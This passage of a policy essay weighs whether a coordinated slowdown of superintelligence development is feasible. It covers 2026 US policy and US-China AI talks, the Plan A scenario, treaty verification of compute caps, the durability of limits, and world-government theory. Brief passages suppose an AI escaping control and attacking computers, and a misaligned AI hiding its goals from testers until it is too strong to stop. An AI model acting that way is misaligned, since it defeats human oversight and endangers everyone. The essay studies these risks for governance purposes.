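On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the companies. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) that the White House was considering making it binding.

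Audits can make a company more careful without slowing it down, and these commitments don't limit what a company may build. The audits could still help with a later slowdown, because auditors would get practice at examining AI laboratories without revealing the laboratories' secrets, which inspectors under a treaty would also have to do.

The US government has used compulsion once, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic through export controls to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, even though the executive order behind it disclaims one.

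The order shows that a government can halt a leading company's product within days, which many people had doubted. It stopped customers from using two finished models for nineteen days, but it did not stop anyone from training the next ones. A superintelligence could be dangerous inside a laboratory before any customer had access to it.

AI development has not slowed by any measure that the companies or their observers publish. In November the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's newest model had set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities and beaten the earlier trend. The evaluation group METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the errors OpenAI's base models make in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Nobody has shown that progress would have been even faster without the warnings, though it might have been.

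### Washington and Beijing

A slowdown would have to bind both China and the United States, and the two governments had discussed AI before the present talks. Their officials met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he didn't think there would be any such discussions if China were leading, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. The United States has not offered to stop, unlike the leader in the situation that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

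The talks became more formal in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials had held their first AI session during trade negotiations. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

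The White House's own fact sheet on the same agreement didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

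That disagreement may matter less than it seems. As long as only a few countries can build the most advanced AI, they could limit it by a treaty among themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with medium-range missiles in 1987. No world authority enforced that treaty. The objection to global governance would become more serious later, once cheaper computing let other countries build superintelligence and the limit had to be enforced on them too.

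The incident channel could help modestly. If an AI system escaped in one country and began attacking computers in another, a prompt warning might keep the second government from mistaking the accident for an act of war. The channel might also alert one government to a danger that only the other had seen. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after a warning. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

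EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before anyone deploys them. China's public summary doesn't mention that. Common tests would help prepare for a slowdown, because the parties need a shared way to recognise a dangerous model. The dialogue was due to meet by the end of November, but by early December there was no public report of a meeting.

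Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. He called this one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but doesn't mention an agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

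The Shenzhen promise covers how armies use AI, not how powerful AI may become. Vaynman and Volpe favour rules of that kind, but even if both governments keep this one, it gives no protection against a misaligned superintelligence, which could act without military authorisation.

The two countries kept competing throughout these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Trump has said that what matters most in the AI race is beating China, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen he spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes'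 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Rivals often negotiate while they compete, so the competition doesn't prove that the talks are empty. The United States and the Soviet Union were still building missiles when they signed SALT I. The chip controls probably slow Chinese developers, but China has every reason to see them as an attempt to win the race rather than to stop it. They also give China a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can disrupt. If it does, controlling the supply of chips would be a less effective way to enforce an agreement to limit AI.

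The table sorts the main steps of 2026 by whom they bind and what they have done to the pace of development.

| Step | Whom it binds | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in July | OpenAI, by its own choice | A temporary stop at one company |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June | Anthropic, by government order | No known effect on training |
| White House Accord | Six American companies, by voluntary promise | None so far |
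| American chip controls | Sellers of chips to China, by law | Probably slower in China, but not in the United States |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, by political promise | None |
| Shenzhen statement on military AI | Both governments, if China shares Bessent's account of it | None, since it concerns use |
| Amodei's law and OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet | None |

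### What voters would accept

American politicians who wanted to do more would probably have public support. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 51% of American adults supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. A few months later, in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proved safe and controllable, and about 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible.

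The last two organisations campaign for stricter control of AI. People also tend to endorse caution when a survey leaves out its drawbacks, and "until it is proved safe" is an easy condition to accept for almost any technology. Respondents may also care little about the subject. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the most likely cause of human extinction, far more chose nuclear war or climate change than AI. All three surveys came before the events of 2026, so they can't show how people reacted to those events.

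Even so, no survey has found a large public demand for faster progress. AI developers are racing in a country where most people say they would rather there were no race. Public opposition eventually held back nuclear power in some countries, but it took decades.

### Two ways to read the record

A hopeful reader can say that the first of the four conditions for a slowdown, noticing the danger in time, is largely met. The warnings came while AI was still too weak to take power, and many came from the people building it. Leaders of rival companies have asked for common limits, and the two most important governments have begun to talk, before anyone has built superintelligence. The United States, by comparison, offered to put the atomic bomb under international control only after building and using it. The steps on AI have also come without a disaster. The OpenAI incident killed nobody, but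 it was alarming enough to make a leading company pause training, and it helped lead more than a thousand of the industry's employees to publicly support preparing for a slowdown.

On the less hopeful reading, the second condition, that every capable builder agrees or is forced to hold back, is unmet because no builder is obliged to do so. The third condition, that the limit holds, can't be tested until there is a limit. The fourth, that there is enough time for the safety work, looks no closer to being met, because AI progress has sped up since the warnings began. The steps taken so far have also required little sacrifice. Companies have promised audits rather than delays, governments have promised to telephone each other, and Anthropic withdrew the only kind of promise that would have required it to stop while others continued.

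Both readings fit the facts, and which one proves right depends largely on how much time is left. Concern about AI has grown quickly, from an open letter that the companies ignored in 2023 to proposals from their own chief executives in 2026. If it had another ten years to grow, binding limits would not be surprising. But the governments have not yet begun to negotiate a limit, and SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate and left both sides with the weapons they already had. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, fifteen months away, and if it succeeds, AI could improve much faster after that.

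## How long must a slowdown last, and what would wear it down?

A coordinated slowdown has to last until the species knows how to make superintelligence safe, and nobody knows how long humans would need. The 2023 open letter called for six months, and Amodei's waiting periods might add a year or so. Detailed plans call for a decade or more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, finds it absurd to suppose that a three-month slowdown would be enough, and he doubts that even ten years would be if only humans did the research (80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, July 2026). A clever AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too strong to stop, so researchers can't count on finding every failure by testing. They may also have to discard several designs and start again. Kokotajlo thinks a few years might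 be enough if researchers first built trustworthy AIs as capable as human researchers and ran a billion of them at a hundred times human speed.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, are less confident that AI can shorten the work, because an AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one may already be misaligned. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a halt that could last decades. They think a five-year pause might cut the risk a lot but might also not be enough.

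One of Kokotajlo's co-authors suggests, in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, that the science might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed. If so, finishing within a decade would require working tens or hundreds of times faster than people do now, and a species that never trusted its AIs to help would have to keep its limit for centuries. The co-author also thinks good management matters more than length, and guesses that the chance of a great future is 20% with no slowdown, 50% with ten years of crude limits on computing, and 95% with ten well-managed years.

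### Ten years, with AI doing much of the work

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends but doesn't predict. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

The two governments forbid AI systems to improve their own software at a runaway pace. Companies must publish how they train their models, so outsiders can check for danger and other countries can catch up. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and the governments hold it there while vast numbers of these AIs work on safety. If the safety problem is still unsolved in 2040, the governments can keep waiting.

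During the delay, companies keep building data centres, since extra computing power lets them use safer but less efficient AI designs. If the deal collapsed, everyone would resume the race with far more computing power than before. Plan A therefore puts new American data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. If either country caught the other cheating, it could destroy the other's new data centres, and both would fall back on stored chips that roughly preserve the old balance between them.

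According to 80,000 Hours, the planners give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, those figures imply a 4–17% chance that humans adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. The estimates may have changed since then. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has changed his view of how likely governments are to adopt the plan, and in October Timewell's business column *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) gave the range as 3–15%.

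### Objections to Plan A

Much of the criticism concerns what would happen if the deal failed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, compares the new data centres to firewood stacked inside a city trying to keep out a fire. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

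So a cheat might win before anyone could react, which would give each side a reason to cheat first. The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought doubts that leaders would carry it out. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would deter them from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy their data centres in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, they would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

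Forethought leans towards doing the reverse at first, with a ban on new computing capacity and slow, supervised improvements in software. If that went badly, governments could still add data centres later, but would find it very hard to demolish existing ones. The drawback is that a secret project can steal software much more easily than it can steal a data centre.

The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping disagree about a new training method, then bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives in. Few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how such disputes would be resolved. The evidence that an AI is dangerous might also be a split opinion among experts, which is less clear than a missile launch detected by radar. One of the plan's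 creators replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a deal that requires a crisis meeting over every ambiguous result has many chances to fail.

The same post gives reasons to doubt that China would want the deal. The plan assumes China will fear falling behind, but China leads in robots, batteries and electricity generation and may expect to catch up in AI. The planners answer that, in that case, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. The deal would also give governments technical access to most of what people and businesses do with AI, which could make it unpopular even among people who fear superintelligence.

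In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader would go much further than Plan A by having governments dismantle the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip those factories. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding the industry might take ten to twenty years, and governments could use that time to restore the deal. Kokotajlo thinks this might be as good as Plan A. He worries, though, that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, might get far ahead in a world without them.

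### A halt for decades, and how to check it

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher want governments to start by building an "off switch", the laws, institutions and equipment needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments might first use it in an emergency, to contain an AI that had escaped. They would then pause development for months or years while they prepared a moratorium that could last decades. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under such a halt and high if the United States races to develop AI, but they call the halt difficult to implement and an incomplete strategy.

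Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat less than some well-known models of 2025 used. Training with more than 10²² would need approval. People could keep using existing AI. The coalition would lift the limits only after researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and broadly agreed that their methods worked.

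Any participant with more than sixteen H100s (a common Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, would have to move its AI chips to monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a small owner acting alone could not easily break it.

The chips are relatively easy to find because a few factories make nearly all of the advanced ones. Investigators could follow sales records, look for unusual electricity use and reward whistleblowers. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new one. Inspectors would then have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. The treaty would give them continuous physical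 access at first, and later rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips. If nobody trusted the devices, countries could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the benefits of existing AI.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what such checks could miss. Governments may have stockpiled chips before the treaty, or may refuse to open military data centres. Many small owners might link their chips over the internet. A hundred legal clusters of sixteen chips each, if they could work together without losing speed, would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, while a single cluster would take four years.

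A trained model is even harder to control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. The largest openly available models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that no copy remains. So Barnett wants governments to stop before anyone trains a model that could take over AI research.

In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, the plan's forecasters give a median estimate that a competent Chinese effort could secretly divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. They give a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake the legal ones or come close enough to force them to act. A defender of the plan, commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, gives a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The forecasters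 and the defender both think the deal is more likely to fail openly than because of a secret project.

### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

A fixed cap on computing permits better models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

Measurements of this progress vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a twofold to sixfold improvement a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the necessary computing halved every 8.4 months, which is about a 2.7-fold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds a median improvement of about tenfold a year, with single cases ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, but calls this method quite unreliable. Barnett quotes estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

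To see what these rates mean for a cap, suppose that the first dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations with present methods. A cap of 10²⁴ then leaves a thousandfold safety margin. If efficiency improves *g* times a year, the margin lasts log(1,000)/log(*g*) years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after five years | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times | 10 years |
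| 2.7 times | About 140 times | 7 years |
| 3 times | 243 times | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | About 7,800 times | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 3 years |
| 60 times | About 780 million times | 1.7 years |

Secret projects also become more affordable as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9. At that rate, training a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.1 million in five years and $1,200 in ten.

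Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on more capable general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, so governments could interview them and notice if many of them disappeared into a secret laboratory. Ideas are still harder to restrict than machines. Plan A would instead publish the research and rely on regulators to stop companies from using dangerous methods. One reader in the *AI 2040* discussion imagines understaffed agencies arguing for months over whether an Indian model has secretly become smarter, and doubts that such regulation could slow progress by more than half.

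The cap might slow the erosion by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two innovations account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help much more in large training runs than in small ones. They were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If gains of this kind need ever-larger computers, progress should slow when the computers stop growing. For example, if nine tenths of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, depended on growth in computing, a cap would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.12-fold, and the thousandfold margin would last 63 years instead of six.

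That would make a long slowdown far more practical, but nobody has tested it under a real cap. Researchers who couldn't use bigger computers might put more effort into using small ones well. One unexpected discovery could also use up several years of margin at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computing about sevenfold.

### The arithmetic of endurance

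People can also end a limit even if the technology doesn't advance. Twenty years span five American presidential terms, and each new leader may doubt the danger or distrust the other side. Barnett adds that AI companies may gain political influence, people may come to depend on AI and want better versions, and a war between the leading powers would make inspections impossible. New countries can enter the race. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would last a couple of years.

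If a limit has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year, the probability that it survives *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading badly in its first ten years. That corresponds to a yearly chance of 6.7%. The table compares it with other rates, including one that falls and one that rises:

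| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 6.7% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 1% at first, rising by a tenth each year | 56% | About 0% | About 0% |

Over a century, whether the yearly risk of the slowdown failing rises or falls matters more than how high it is in the first year. The risk might fall as inspectors gain experience, companies find other ways to make money and a generation grows up expecting nobody to rush to build superintelligence. New technology could help too. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that the scenario's deal becomes more stable once reliable lie detectors make cheating hard to conceal. But memories of whatever frightened people into agreeing to the limit fade, and if algorithms keep improving,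 more groups become able to break it each year. Barnett judges better algorithms almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can change its mind. So without restrictions on research, the risk seems more likely to rise than fall.

When species differ, the average risk of collapse can understate how many slowdowns would last. Suppose that among species that adopt a limit, half face a 1% yearly chance that it collapses and half face a 10% chance. The average is 5.5%, and a limit with that rate would have only a 6% chance of lasting fifty years. Yet about 30% of the species would keep their limits that long, nearly all of them from the lower-risk half. A few species with very stable institutions could therefore account for most long slowdowns, even if the typical species would fail.

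After a collapse, the species might also negotiate a new limit if it still had a few years before it could finish superintelligence, as the dismantling proposal assumes. The survival formula leaves out this possibility because it covers only the first failure.

### What waiting costs

Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Matolcsi reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so a 500-year delay would lose about one part in ten million. Someone who cares mainly about how much of the universe ends up in good hands should accept that delay if it raises the chance of success by even one in ten million.

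On this view, other dangers matter far more than the loss of galaxies. If a species had a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself through war or disease, that risk would be five million times as large as the yearly loss of galaxies, and about 39% of such species would be gone after 500 years. The best reason for such a species not to wait for centuries is that it might die out before the slowdown ended.

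For people alive now, a long slowdown could mean dying before superintelligence could save them. About 60 million people, roughly 0.75% of the population, die each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. In the 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people. He thinks building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas Kokotajlo has likened even Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone. If people could expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 more if they built it and survived, building it would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, it is best to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

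Someone who shares his focus could still support a slowdown. If superintelligence now had a 20% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would lower existing people's chance of being saved by about 0.6 percentage points (80% of 0.75%). Waiting would be worthwhile as long as each year of safety work reduced the risk by more than that. Ten years that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would be worthwhile, but another forty that cut it from 10% to 5% would not. A government that answered to living voters might therefore want to lift the limit while the risk was still far higher than someone concerned with the distant future would accept.

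## Would a species with one government find it easier?

Both Plan A and the draft treaty depend on rival governments keeping an agreement for a decade or more. A species with one government would have no rival to negotiate with or fall behind.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the main features of its territory, including taxes and who holds which land. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic whose citizens disagreed about nearly everything. Even a society without a central office could qualify if everybody followed one moral code that rewarded those who kept it. A planet-wide government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

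All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom suggests that species with this ability may develop very differently in the long run from species without it.

### How one authority removes the race

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (useful inventions) and grey ones (mixed blessings). The urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless people have left the "semi-anarchic default condition".

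That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when national security is at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

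One of his examples closely resembles the AI problem. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Suppose the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of ignition, and settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait.

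A single world government would have had an easy decision about the atomic bomb, because it would have had no Hitler to race. It could have waited ten years and lost only ten years' use of the bomb, which it might not have wanted anyway if it had no enemies. In a stag hunt, a builder races because it doubts that its rival will hold back. A single government has no rival, so it will wait as long as it thinks the danger outweighs the benefit of going early.

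A single government would end competition between states, but people within it could still develop AI on their own. If better algorithms let a small group build superintelligence on ordinary computers, the government would have to watch individuals. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A long slowdown might eventually require something like this even in a united species, and many people would consider such surveillance terrible.

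### Three ways to escape competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers how competition can push a species in a direction that almost none of its members would have chosen. The main example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had chosen this for the species.

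Assadi finds three things that could prevent such an outcome. A world government could ban practices that give their users an unwanted advantage. Independent powers could coordinate strongly enough to give them up together. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore what its neighbours did.

Independent powers can sometimes coordinate without a higher authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers themselves watched for cheating.

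Governments can't watch each other's laboratories so easily. They could put large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they broke an agreement, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But Assadi also describes a 2015 programming contest that shows how hard it is to trust a shared machine. Entrants had to write software for verifying nuclear warheads that looked sound to expert judges but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material. A single government could reduce this problem by building its own equipment and sending its own inspectors.

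The sea was a defence for some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, because farmers couldn't reach them until ships improved. A society with similar protection could keep its AI weak while its neighbour built superintelligence. This would remove the fear of losing that makes rivals race, but it wouldn't be a coordinated slowdown, because the neighbour could continue. Defence seems the least promising of the three escapes for AI, because it would have to work against an attacker far more intelligent than the defenders.

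If competition always wins when all three are missing, its chance of determining the future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each chance assumes that the earlier escapes have failed. With invented figures of 70%, 60% and 90%, the product is about 38%. Assadi gives no estimate, but points out that anyone who considers such a future very unlikely must be very confident that at least one of the escapes will be available.

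Assadi is concerned with the whole future, and notes that a world government could last a million years and still cover only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life. But a world government that lasted only a century might be enough for a slowdown, if it existed at the right time.

### China's fleets and Japan's guns

No government has ever ruled all humans, so the closest tests come from large countries that were united and had little to fear from outsiders.

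Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven huge fleets across the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He, some as far as East Africa. The Yongle emperor started the voyages. His son stopped them on taking the throne in 1424, his grandson sent one more fleet, and the court then ended the voyages for good. There was no rival Chinese state to continue them. Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to Castile after the king of Portugal turned it down.

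The case is weaker than it looks. The voyages cost a great deal and earned little, and the court also had to defend its northern border against the Mongols. Ending them saved money and didn't require the court to resist a temptation, and nobody stopped the fleets for fear of a global catastrophe. Private merchants also kept sailing, often illegally. Still, one court could end a very large project by decree. It could also restart the project, and it changed course three times in about ten years, so a slowdown that depended on one ruler would be at risk every time an emperor died.

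Japan's experience with guns seems closer to the AI problem. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers for the warlords fighting over the country. The Tokugawa shoguns united Japan after 1600 and took control of gunmaking. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, described how the Japanese then went back to the sword, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained warrior. He took this as evidence that a country can renounce an advanced weapon.

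Historians of Japan have disputed much of Perrin's account. David Howell, for example, points out that Tokugawa Japan had plenty of guns, most of them held by farmers, who used them against boar and other animals. Lords also kept guns in their armouries, and samurai went on studying gunnery. The main change was that guns stopped improving, because without wars few people had reason to pay for better ones. Many Japanese soldiers still had matchlocks in the 1850s, about a century and a half after European armies had replaced theirs.

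The historians' version may support the case for singletons better than Perrin's does, because it doesn't depend on the tastes of a warrior class. Once a single government had ended the wars, demand for better weapons faded without anyone having to renounce them. The effect would be weaker for AI, which people also want for medicine, convenience and profit.

Japan's long peace ended after Commodore Perry arrived with American steam warships in 1853. The shoguns had limited technology in Japan but could not limit it elsewhere. As *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* recounts, within fifteen years the country had a new regime and was rushing to catch up. A planet with one government would face no such outside power unless aliens came or some of its own people settled beyond its reach. The shogunate also had troubles at home and might have fallen without Perry, but by then it had lasted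 about 250 years, five times as long as a fifty-year slowdown.

### Would unity come before AI?

Bostrom thinks that life originating on Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. He thinks one way this could happen is that somebody gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up. A species that united this way would do so only after its AI race, too late for unity to make a slowdown easier.

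Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argues that a system of rival states must eventually end in a world state, meaning a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his theory, people and groups struggle to have others recognise their own standing, while competition between states makes weapons and wars increasingly destructive, until no state can protect itself alone. The struggle for recognition then gradually gives the states a shared identity. The system passes through a society of states, a world society and collective security before reaching a world state, and each stage is a response to the instability of the one before. Wendt guesses that humans will get there within 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

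Wendt compares this kind of process to a puppy growing up. The puppy doesn't aim to become a dog, but it will become one unless disease or death intervenes. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that a world state is not inevitable, because human agency matters too much. Wendt accepts that people's choices affect the route and the speed, but he thinks every route leads to a world state. Another weakness of the comparison is that people know what puppies become from seeing many grow up, but nobody has seen a system of states reach maturity.

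Even if Wendt is right, a world state may form too late to slow AI development. His argument depends on weapons terrible enough to make war intolerable, and a species that can build such weapons may be close to building computers. Humans built their first atomic bombs and electronic computers in the same decade, and 81 years after the first bomb they have not united. Suppose that after inventing nuclear weapons, a species has a 1-in-150 chance of uniting each year. If superintelligence becomes possible 90 years after the bomb, about 45% of such species will have united by then. If it takes 200 years, about 74% will have. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether a species unites before superintelligence becomes possible matters as much as whether it ever unites.

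Some species might unite much earlier, because of their biology or because their planet made conquest easy. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulation of how land affects political unity to explain why China has so often been a single empire while Europe has stayed divided among several independent, competing powers.

The simulation divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Each hexagon started as a separate state, and the simulation ran for 500 rounds of five years, from 1000 BCE to 1500 CE. In each round, hexagons with good farmland were more likely to come into conflict with a neighbour. If the two hexagons belonged to different states, the states fought, and a winner annexed the other side's hexagon. Border hexagons could also break away, especially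 if they were hard to reach or belonged to a state with a long frontier.

A state's chance of winning depended on the farm output of all its land and on the ground where it fought. If the two sides had outputs *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, the first side won with probability

*Y*₁/(*Y*₁ + *Y*₂) × 1/(1 + *d*)

where *d* measures how much mountains, heat or cold hinder an army. On easy ground, *d* is 0, and a state with three times its rival's output wins 75% of the time. In country more rugged than nine tenths of the land, *d* is at least 2. At exactly 2, the stronger state wins only 25% of the time, the weaker wins 8%, and the remaining two thirds of wars change nothing.

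Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors ran the simulation 30 times. They measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region and adding up the squares, which gives 1 for a single empire and 0.2 for five equal states. China passed 0.5 after about 300 rounds, or around 500 CE, and approached 1 by the end. Europe was still at about 0.2. They then removed features of the land to find out which ones mattered:

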